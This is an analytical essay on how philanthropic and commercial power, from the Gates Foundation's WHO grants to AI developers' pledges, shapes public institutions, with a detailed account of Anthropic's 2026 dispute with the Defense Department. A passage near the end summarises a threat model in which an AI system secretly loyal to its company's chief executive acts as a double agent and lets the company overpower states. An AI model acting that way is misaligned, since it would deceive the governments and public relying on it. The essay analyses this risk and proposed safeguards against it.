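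Funding experts may have a stronger effect than funding data. In a memo that leaked in 2008, Arata Kochi, then head of WHO's malaria programme, complained that so many leading malaria scientists depended on Gates Foundation money that WHO struggled to find independent reviewers. The foundation also spends heavily in countries that give a lot of aid. *The Gates Foundation’s network diplomacy in European donor countries* reports that British organisations received more than $3.5 billion from it between 1997 and 2024, and argues that such grants help to shape policy and public debate. Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, whose staff often advise British governments on global health, received over $300 million each.

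Recipients may also hold back criticism because they fear losing the next grant. This is hard to observe because a donor need not threaten anyone, but the fear is reasonable, since a large donor can be hard to replace. After President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, the organisation had a funding gap of $1 billion in November 2025. By February 2026 the gap was still about $640 million, or 15% of its two-year budget, according to Health Policy Watch's *Want to Become the Next WHO Director-General?*. A South African research director who also advises the Gates Foundation told Undark (2025) that nobody could replace the American agencies that had funded research in the country. The foundation itself plans to close by the end of 2045.

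### The Gates Foundation and WHO

WHO's member states pay compulsory "assessed" contributions based on their wealth and population. The rest of its income comes from voluntary contributions by states, foundations and other organisations. Voluntary money makes up around nine-tenths of the total, and donors earmark almost all of it, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, a 2025 summary of research by Jonathan Kennedy and Tiddhi Thakrar. The Gates Foundation provided 9.5% of WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023. Only the United States gave more, so the foundation may well be the largest contributor now.

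Kennedy and Thakrar went through all 640 grants, together worth $5.5 billion, that the foundation made to WHO between 2000 and 2024. The categories below overlap because many polio grants also paid for vaccines.

| Purpose | Amount | Share of Gates grants to WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | More than 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | Almost 60% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | $2.9 billion | More than half |
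| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

Non-communicable diseases cause 74% of deaths worldwide but received less than 1% of the money. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Gates Foundation’s grants to the World Health Organization, 1998-2022*, found that the foundation had earmarked all its grants.

Kennedy and Thakrar conclude that WHO does too much of what donors like and too little of what they don't. The grant data only partly support this, because they show what the Gates Foundation paid for but not what WHO would have done without the money. Polio fits the criticism poorly, since WHO's member states resolved to eradicate the disease in 1988, before the foundation existed. A disease's share of deaths is also a poor guide to how much money it should get, because a dollar may prevent many more deaths from measles than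 from heart disease.

The criticism is stronger on health systems, which matter for almost everything WHO does and are important in its own strategy. Earmarking also makes it hard for WHO to respond when circumstances change. Lawrence Gostin, a global health law expert, made this point to Undark about the American withdrawal, saying that money a foundation has given for polio can't cover a shortfall elsewhere.

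The Gates Foundation does not run WHO. It supplies about a tenth of WHO's income, and governments earmark money too, whereas in the example above a single donor decided 86% of discretionary spending. WHO's problem is that many donors each decide how part of its money is spent, which leaves the member states little to decide collectively. A government that earmarks money at least answers to voters, but a German minister answers to German voters, and the programme may be in Malawi.

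Defenders of the foundation can point to large health gains. It helped to set up Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries. *Agencies* (2011), a news item, cites estimates that Gavi's programmes had already prevented several million child deaths, and Gavi now puts the number at more than 20 million, counting future deaths. Governments also pay for Gavi, so the foundation can claim only some of the credit, but even a small share of 20 million is a great many children. The foundation favours vaccines partly because it can count doses and estimate deaths prevented. The effect of a better-run health ministry is much harder to measure, and a donor who insists on measurable results will tend to underfund such work even if it is valuable.

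The other defence is that states created the gap. Kennedy and Thakrar largely accept this, and blame member states for failing over four decades to raise assessed contributions in line with WHO's needs. State funding has not been steady either. American contributions varied between $163 million and $816 million a year over a decade, according to *USA’s exit from the WHO and freeze on USAID funds globally*. This is a good argument for accepting the foundation's money but a weaker one for accepting its terms, since the foundation could have given some of it without earmarking.

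### What AI developers have promised

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may contribute a further 2% of the shares each time the company's value gains another 50% on a set starting value. The fund could therefore grow much faster than the company. If Anthropic's value rose by 50% and the board added the shares, the fund would hold 7% of the company instead of 5%, and its stake would be worth 2.1 times as much.

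If the company were worth $2 trillion, the initial 5% would be worth $100 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). A fund of that size that gave away 5% a year would spend $5 billion, more than twice WHO's yearly budget, but the Anthropic fund has no obligation to spend at that rate.

Anthropic has also said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, mostly through other pledges. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, and about half of the employees take part in a company scheme that matches the shares they pledge, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

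The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is further along. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, in areas including curing diseases and AI's effects on jobs.

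When Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk, who owns an AI developer, said that ordinary people should get the shares themselves. VandeHei and Allen report that he then pledged one share of SpaceX, his rocket company, to every American child.

| Funder | Promised | Paid | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares, possibly more later | No recipients named by 21 October 2026 | Anthropic, which will own the fund |
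| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in the year from March 2026 | $41 million in 2025, and several hundred million dollars in the eight months to December 2026 | The foundation's board |
| Elon Musk | One SpaceX share for every American child in 2027, worth about $10.5 billion in all | Nothing when he made the pledge | Musk |

*OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief from TMTPost, reports the OpenAI Foundation's recent payments and the $1 billion of commitments it approved in those eight months. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's conduct since its restructuring.

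Anthropic had not said by 21 October who would oversee its fund (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). Unless the company creates a separate body with real powers, its own board will make the decisions. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a trust elects four of the seven directors, and a company owned by the founders holds a majority of the votes that elect the other three. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, which is a real safeguard against the fund serving investors. But existing trustees choose new ones, and the workers the fund may try to help have no vote.

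Musk's pledge would give him little control over any public programme, because every child would get the same thing and no agency would have to apply for it. It could still win him political goodwill. In July 2026, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband similarly pledged about $320 million in shares to two million children. They plan to deliver the shares through Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children, which would associate the gift with the president's programme. Sam Altman has suggested instead that the government own part of OpenAI.

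Programmes in schools and public services resemble the WHO case more closely. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, announced an academy to train 400,000 teachers over five years in how to use AI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised it $23 million between them. Teachers need training, but all three companies sell AI products that schools may buy, and teachers tend to keep using the tools they learned on.

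The OpenAI Foundation has been more careful about this in its People-First AI Fund. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million, including groups that help people get housing or disability benefits. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI tools or none. The foundation still steers nonprofits somewhat, because it chose ones that were exploring how AI could help their work. This gives a charity that would rather hire another caseworker a reason to write its application about AI.

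AI developers also differ from the Gates Foundation in what they fund. Gates made his money from software and gave much of it to vaccination, which had little to do with Microsoft. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the economy, and governments may rely on the results when they decide how to tax or regulate companies like Anthropic. This research should be done, and it could be excellent. But the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues already saw influencing academic research as an industry tactic, and sums this large make such influence more plausible.

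### The American rules on private foundations

The main American law on this kind of giving dates from 1969, when Congress wanted to stop wealthy families from using foundations to avoid tax and keep control of companies. It applies to private foundations, which are charities, such as the Gates Foundation, that get most of their money from one person, family or company.

The law forbids almost all deals between a foundation and its insiders, such as its major donors and managers, even at a fair price. Insiders who break this rule on self-dealing pay a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year until they undo the deal, and 200% if they fail to undo it. But the rule doesn't cover indirect gains. If a software billionaire's foundation pays for computing lessons, the billionaire's company may gain customers, which the law would usually treat as an incidental benefit. Foundations have their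 own policies for some conflicts that the law doesn't cover. Under the Gates Foundation policy described in *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, an employee with a role at a possible grantee had to disclose it and stay out of decisions on the grant. This policy guards against bias among the foundation's staff but doesn't limit the foundation's influence over the grantee.

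Private foundations must also pay out about 5% of the value of their investments each year. This stops donors from taking a tax deduction and then leaving the money untouched. The rule doesn't limit foundations' influence over public bodies and probably increases it, since a grant to WHO counts towards the 5% however tightly the foundation earmarks it.

The rule on lobbying comes closest to addressing the problem. It heavily taxes any money a private foundation spends to influence specific legislation. However, it exempts nonpartisan research, as well as technical advice that a legislature has requested in writing, and it doesn't cover decisions by government agencies. A foundation can therefore pay for the statistics that a health ministry uses to set its priorities, and discuss them with the minister.

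For AI money, the larger gap is in which organisations the law covers. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation. If it were, the 5% payout rule would require it to distribute more than $8 billion a year on assets of $167 billion. It gave $41 million in 2025, though it received its stake only that October, when OpenAI finished restructuring. It has since committed $1 billion, which is still far below $8 billion. Another of the 1969 rules generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares, and would be hard to reconcile with the foundation's control of OpenAI.

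Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company, an ordinary business form, and not a charity. Anthropic says this lets it switch between forms of giving, which is a fair reason because the 1969 rules make direct payments to individuals cumbersome. But such companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations do. The public knows what the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025 because the foundation had to file a tax return. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the fund's public benefit harder to assess, EconoTimes reports.

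Anthropic has promised that the fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. This is a voluntary version of one of the 1969 rules, and it leaves much the same gap, because the fund could still pay for research that officials rely on. Anthropic can also keep lobbying with its other money.

### WHO's framework for dealing with donors

A public body can also set rules for the money it accepts, which would work whatever the donor's legal form. WHO's members did this in 2016 with the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors. According to Daugirdas's *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026), developing countries led the effort because they wanted to reclaim control from private donors. By 2012, the Gates Foundation was giving WHO more than any state except the United States.

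The framework requires WHO to check outside organisations for conflicts of interest before working with them, and to list those organisations in a public register. WHO may not deal with the tobacco or arms industries, or take a company's money for a project if the company has a direct commercial interest in the outcome. A school authority with a similar rule would have found it hard to accept money from AI companies for training teachers to use AI.

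But the framework deals with donors who have something to gain, and the Gates Foundation is not trying to sell WHO anything. It thinks vaccines are the best use of the money. The framework doesn't limit earmarking or the share of WHO's budget that may come from one donor, and it doesn't apply to governments, which earmark a great deal. In early 2017, less than a year after adopting it, WHO admitted the Gates Foundation to "official relations", which lets it attend meetings of WHO's governing bodies.

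The WHO Foundation, a separate body set up in 2020 to attract new donors, can raise money from sources that WHO may not approach directly. Academics and campaigners worried that companies with a conflict of interest would give money to WHO through it. Little was known about the Foundation's donors before *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* (Maani, Adrion and Collin, 2025) analysed its disclosures.

Daugirdas argues that states are still in charge, because private organisations can take part in global governance only while states let them. That is legally right, but if WHO's members turned the Gates Foundation away, they would have to replace nearly a tenth of WHO's income or drop the programmes the foundation pays for. They have already found it hard to replace the American money.

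The more direct remedy is for states to pay more themselves. In 2022 WHO's members agreed to aim for assessed contributions that cover half of its core budget by 2030–31, and in May 2025 they approved a second increase of 20% in these contributions. They also cut the planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, and some of the new money will only replace what the United States used to pay.

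## Controlling what governments need

When a government depends on a product it can't replace, the supplier can set conditions on how the government uses it, or refuse to provide it. A government that runs its army's communications over one company's satellites may have no alternative to them, whereas WHO's members could in principle replace one donor's money with anyone else's.

A supplier's leverage depends on how long replacing it would take and how much the government would lose in the meantime. If a ministry could switch to equally good software in a week, the supplier's conditions would just be a reason to switch. If switching took two years and the country was at war, the ministry would probably accept them. But a company that gets most of its income from one government can't easily refuse it, however hard the company is to replace.

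### How companies came to hold military capability

Kris (2026), a former head of the US Justice Department's National Security Division, argues in *Non-State Entities and National Security* that defence and intelligence agencies now depend on companies for technology, data and talent. He writes that the American government played a key role in developing microelectronics, radar, satellite navigation and the internet in the twentieth century, but that companies now often lead in cloud computing, advanced chips, biometrics and autonomous systems. He admits that one can overstate the change, since governments probably still lead in cryptography and a private company invented the Teflon used in the Apollo programme.

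Data moved to the private sector because companies that offer free online services make money by collecting information about their users. Data brokers combine and sell this information, and far more of it is for sale than American intelligence agencies could lawfully collect by other means. Skilled people moved partly because working conditions are better in the private sector, which now employs leading experts in fields such as satellite imagery and intercepted communications.

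This control matters because the companies sometimes refuse government requests. Arms makers rarely do, since they sell almost entirely to their own government and to foreign armies it approves. Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn most of their money from civilian and foreign customers, so refusing a defence ministry puts less of their revenue at risk. Google decided in 2018 to stop helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a military AI programme, though it later reversed that decision. Microsoft blocked some Israeli surveillance in Gaza. Governments also regulate these companies less tightly than they regulated AT&T, which was a supervised monopoly for much of the last century.

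Kris's most useful point is that a company keeps more control over a service than over a product it has sold. Once an army buys a tank, the manufacturer has no say in where the army drives it. But an army that subscribes to a cloud service or a satellite network needs the company to keep providing it, so the company can change its terms or stop. The company also finds it harder to disclaim responsibility for what the army does with the service, so its staff and the public press it to set limits.

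For example, Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022, and Ukraine's military command came to depend on it. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, writes in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that Ukraine asked Musk months later to extend coverage to Crimea so that it could attack Russian naval vessels with submarine drones. Musk refused, fearing escalation, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Ukraine needed his agreement because SpaceX still controlled the service, whereas it could have used ordinary radios bought from SpaceX without asking. Bremmer says that Musk altered the course of the war. It is hard to know whether the Crimea decision did so, because the attack might have failed anyway, but Musk did decide whether Ukraine could attempt it.

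### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let defence users do things its ordinary terms forbid, such as offensive cyber operations. But it barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

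These limits existed only in the contract. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see what the Department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

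On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the Californian order, later pointed out that the threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

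Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had banned: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Department objected to letting a private company decide which lawful uses it could make of a tool it relied on.

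Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, set out the security argument in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could change how Claude behaved and might disable it during a military operation. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military decisions. He later explained that its leaders had told him the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic had offered exceptions as a concession, but a commander might reasonably think that having to phone a company during an operation gave the company a veto.

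Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts the Department's case more moderately. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because the military then cannot be sure what it will be able to do. This argument is serious because commanders have to plan around their tools, and voters cannot remove Amodei as they can the politicians who direct a war.

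Anthropic replied that it had never tried to direct particular operations. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object to the use its executive had asked about. The terms were also known in advance, and the Department was free to buy from another supplier.

The ban on mass surveillance most likely mattered so much to both sides because nobody is sure how much surveillance existing law already prohibits. The government can buy large amounts of commercial data about Americans, and AI could let it analyse far more of this data than human analysts could. Some of that analysis might be legal even though most people would call it mass surveillance, and the contract would have prohibited it.

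### Two laws and two courts

The Department relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
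| Risk that the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| First ruling | Suspended the designation, 26 March 2026 | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April 2026 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Department by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Court's view of why the Department acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

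Lin found that the government had largely abandoned Michael's main argument. It no longer disputed that Anthropic had no way to access a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. Its remaining claim was that the Department couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic.

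Some of her strongest evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage was what they did next. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic had said that it had no "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department can't keep using an old version forever. He found that Anthropic's speech on AI safety was protected, but that the Department had excluded the company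 for refusing the contract term. He also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

Katsas's point about new versions extends Kris's argument beyond subscriptions, to products that seem to be sold outright. Much like a tank manufacturer, Anthropic hands over a finished product and then can't access or change it. But AI improves so quickly that the Department will soon want the next model, and Anthropic decides how to train it.

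But this is true of every AI developer. If retraining a model creates the risk, Anthropic differs from the others only in having refused the Department's terms. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its own conditions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Henderson's reading seems better, because if the Department dislikes an honest supplier's terms, it can already protect itself by buying from someone else.

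The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling threatens all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...*). The petition was still pending in November. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive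 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Meanwhile the Department has been replacing Claude. As of 11 September, it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after the designation (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Seven months is a long time during an armed conflict, and in April the D.C. Circuit cited the conflict then under way as a reason not to interfere. Hegseth had also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months. Anthropic therefore had some leverage, but it gave up most of it by offering to help with the move.

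The government had more leverage. Cancelling a $200 million agreement would have hurt Anthropic only a little. But many of its customers also work for the military, and the company told Lin's court that it could therefore lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full set of measures took effect. The government offered no evidence to rebut this.

### Do technology companies rival states?

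Bremmer has made the best-known case that they do. In 2021 he called the new order "technopolar", meaning that large technology companies had become geopolitical actors themselves, as he explained in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (Bremmer, 2021). The case depends on three claims:

- **Control.** A few companies control technology that governments and economies can't do without.
- **Independence.** The companies decide for themselves how to use that control. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, technology companies acted against those involved without any government telling them to.
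- **Weak governments.** States can't bring the companies back under control, because laws take too long to write and change too little.

Bremmer concluded from these points that people should think of the biggest technology companies as similar to states. He was less sure that governments were weak than he was of his other points, and one of the three futures he sketched in 2021 had states reasserting control.

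*“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* (2022), by Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, mainly attacks the claim about weak governments. Drezner points out that China prevented the sale of TikTok to an American company, and that the United States restricted chip exports to China even though this hurt large American firms. Musk, supposedly the most independent of all, needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and had promised to follow the European Union's rules for online platforms. Drezner accepts that technology companies affect world politics but thinks they depend on states more than states depend on them. He also cites Meta's falling share price as evidence that corporate power is short-lived, which looks weaker now that Meta has recovered.

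Events in 2026 mostly support Drezner. The American government excluded one of the world's leading AI developers from defence work and, in June, used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. But his examples are China, the United States and the European Union, which have huge markets and can punish a company severely. Ukraine had no such leverage over SpaceX, and it needed Starlink far more than Musk needed Ukraine as a customer. A technology company can rival a weak state, or a state in an emergency, while still being far less powerful than the United States.

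Comparing companies with countries by size adds little to this debate. Companies such as Google and Amazon are worth more than many small countries produce in a year, but a company's value is the price of all its expected future profits, not of one year's output. Small countries also have the power to tax and arrest people, which companies lack.

By May 2025 Bremmer had changed his mind about independence and thought the greater danger was a fusion of company and state power. Building advanced AI takes so much energy, money and political help that companies need the state's support, and some of their owners have decided to take over the government instead of escaping its control. His main example was Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then received broad authority over the federal government while still running his companies.

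This revision concedes much of Drezner's argument that companies need states, but it keeps the claim about control. Its weakness became apparent when Musk left his government role at the end of that month and soon fell out publicly with Trump, which suggests that his authority had depended on the president all along. Kris gives a more accurate account, in which companies limit what states can do, and states use contracts, investigations and threats to dominate companies. A government that controls a firm like Microsoft gains influence over civilian life as well as defence, because the same firm serves both.

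Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to an assumption underneath the whole debate, that whatever power a company gains a state must lose. They sort dealings between states and AI companies into four kinds:

| | Adds to the other's power | Reduces the other's power |
|---|---|---|
| **What a state does to a company** | Subsidies, research grants, priority access to chips and energy | Antitrust cases, export controls, compulsory safety tests |
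| **What a company does for or to a state** | Military and surveillance tools, more efficient public services | Lobbying, threats to relocate, secrecy about how models work |

Anthropic and the Defense Department went through all four within a year. The Department awarded a contract, Anthropic supplied a useful tool, Anthropic limited its use, and the Department excluded Anthropic. Both gained at first and may have lost from the exclusion. The framework is a good corrective to talk of a single contest, but it only classifies what happens and doesn't predict who will win when a company and a state disagree. Singh and Reuel also say it is hard to tell whether companies weaken states deliberately or by accident.

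None of these writers was describing AI that could outmatch an army. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that AI could become that powerful. She starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already have to use AI to find flaws in their code before attackers using AI do. She expects fraud detection, policing and eventually national defence to need AI for the same reason.

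At present no country has to rely on one company for this, because the leading developers are within a few months of each other. But if AI takes over AI research and progress becomes much faster, a lead of a few months would be worth far more than it is today. The leading company's system might be so much better than everyone else's that only the same system could defend against it. Police and armies would then depend completely on one supplier. If that company had trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, officials would be relying on something like a staff of double agents. The company could also keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

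Cotra's argument challenges Drezner's view that states will keep the upper hand, though hers is about the future and he was writing about 2022. She makes it conditional on progress speeding up sharply once AI can do AI research, and nobody knows whether it will. The best reply is that a government would probably act first. It has jurisdiction over the company's staff, buildings and computers while the company is still weak, and could even nationalise it. That reply works only if officials know what the company has built, but a developer could use a model internally for months before anyone outside learned how capable it was.

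She proposes two rules, both of which would need outside inspectors. Companies would have to sell any model that they use internally, so that no company could keep its best system to itself. They would also have to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. The requirement to sell has a serious drawback. Anthropic first offered Mythos to selected partners for defensive security work, and a rule that made it sell the model to anyone would have given attackers access at the same time as those partners.

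### Tools for governments and suppliers

The most direct way for a government to reduce its dependence on a supplier is to buy from several. Kris recommends that defence and intelligence agencies favour this approach in major programmes, and points to the Pentagon's cloud computing contracts as a model. The Pentagon planned to give one company its entire JEDI contract, but cancelled that plan in 2021 and divided the replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Using several suppliers costs more, because somebody has to make their systems work together, but no single supplier can hold up the programme.

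For AI, the second supplier has to be ready before a dispute starts. Anthropic's clearance to support top-secret projects took 18 months of vetting, and the Department and its contractors test each new model before using it. A list of approved companies is not much help if none of the alternatives has been vetted and tested. It also wouldn't help if every supplier refused the same thing. That is possible, since some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Cotra adds that deliberately keeping several developers level could intensify their race and leave them less time for safety work.

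Governments can also change the terms on which they buy. The Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys for other American agencies, now require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use". Britain has focused on making suppliers support a product throughout its life. Kris suggests governments could also have more power to cancel contracts on national security grounds.

An "any lawful use" clause settles who decides, but it protects the public only as far as the law does. Kris accepts that governments which refuse private limits may need stronger legal ones. This seems right, and the law should come first. If Congress decided how far agencies may use AI to analyse commercial data about Americans, Amodei and Hegseth would not have to settle the question in a contract.

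The clause also does little about Katsas's worry that a supplier might train the next model differently. A better contract would let the government keep running the version it has tested, require notice of important changes, and oblige the supplier to help if the government switches to a competitor. Anthropic offered that help voluntarily, but another company might not.

Building public AI capacity would further reduce governments' dependence on developers. Singh and Reuel suggest that governments recruit AI developers, invest in public-sector projects and build their own computing infrastructure. Kris would amend the Defense Production Act so that the government could fund an alternative when one company controls a critical capability. Matching the leading developers would be extremely expensive, and a public laboratory would have to compete with them for staff. A government could more easily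 keep a somewhat weaker model of its own for essential work, so that losing a supplier would worsen the service but not stop it. It could start from a model that anyone can download, although the best of these are Chinese, which makes them awkward for the Pentagon to use.

These measures all strengthen the government's position, so suppliers also need protection from the government. Kris proposes making officials disclose side deals with companies, because coercion is harder when everyone can see the terms. He would also strengthen the rule that government may not make benefits conditional on giving up constitutional rights, and give companies a clear right to sue if officials coerce or retaliate against them. Anthropic could sue under existing law, but the two courts disagreed about whether it had suffered retaliation. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by amending the 2018 law to require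 evidence of deliberate subversion.

Such protection should not let companies sue over every lost contract. Lin's order left the Department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from any AI supplier. The law can preserve that freedom while stopping officials from punishing a company by interfering in its business with others.

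## Acting before regulators, and the rules companies write for themselves

A government that buys AI can argue over the contract, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic, but officials have no say when a developer releases a product before any law covers it. By the time they write rules, millions of people may be using the product, and the only detailed rules for it may be the company's own.

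### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules for it. Legislatures have good reasons to be slow. They consult the people a law will affect, bargain over the text and give everyone time to prepare. A company can decide on its own to release a product, and AI developers now do so every few months.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Faster legislation wouldn't solve this, because legislators still wouldn't know early on what to put in the law.

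Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June 2026, but nobody can recall a model the public has downloaded. By this reasoning, regulators should look at downloadable models earlier, even when they are somewhat less capable.

Governments were better placed to influence the internet, which began as a Defense Department project in 1969. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, recounts how federal agencies defined its protocols for two decades, so the companies that arrived in the 1990s built on a public foundation. AI developers built their own foundation with private money, and industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024. Officials therefore have less influence over AI and know less about where it is heading.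 Kim adds that the developers don't fully understand their systems either, and learn what a larger model can do by building it.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Union fell behind even though the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released.

| Date | The AI Act | AI releases around that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | GitHub and OpenAI preview Copilot, a coding assistant, in June |
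| December 2022 | Member states agree their position | OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, with new duties for general-purpose models | OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text | Google had announced Gemini that week |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI releases o1, which reasons at length before answering, in September |
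| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses begin | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released its R1 model in January |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 five days later |
| July 2026 | An amendment postpones the duties for high-risk uses, six days before they were due to start | Anthropic had given selected partners its Mythos model in April |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses and put duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, but it had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT could screen applicants, write poems and debug software, so the legislators had to add a chapter for models like it during negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the makers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final law kept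 binding duties, but these began two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later.
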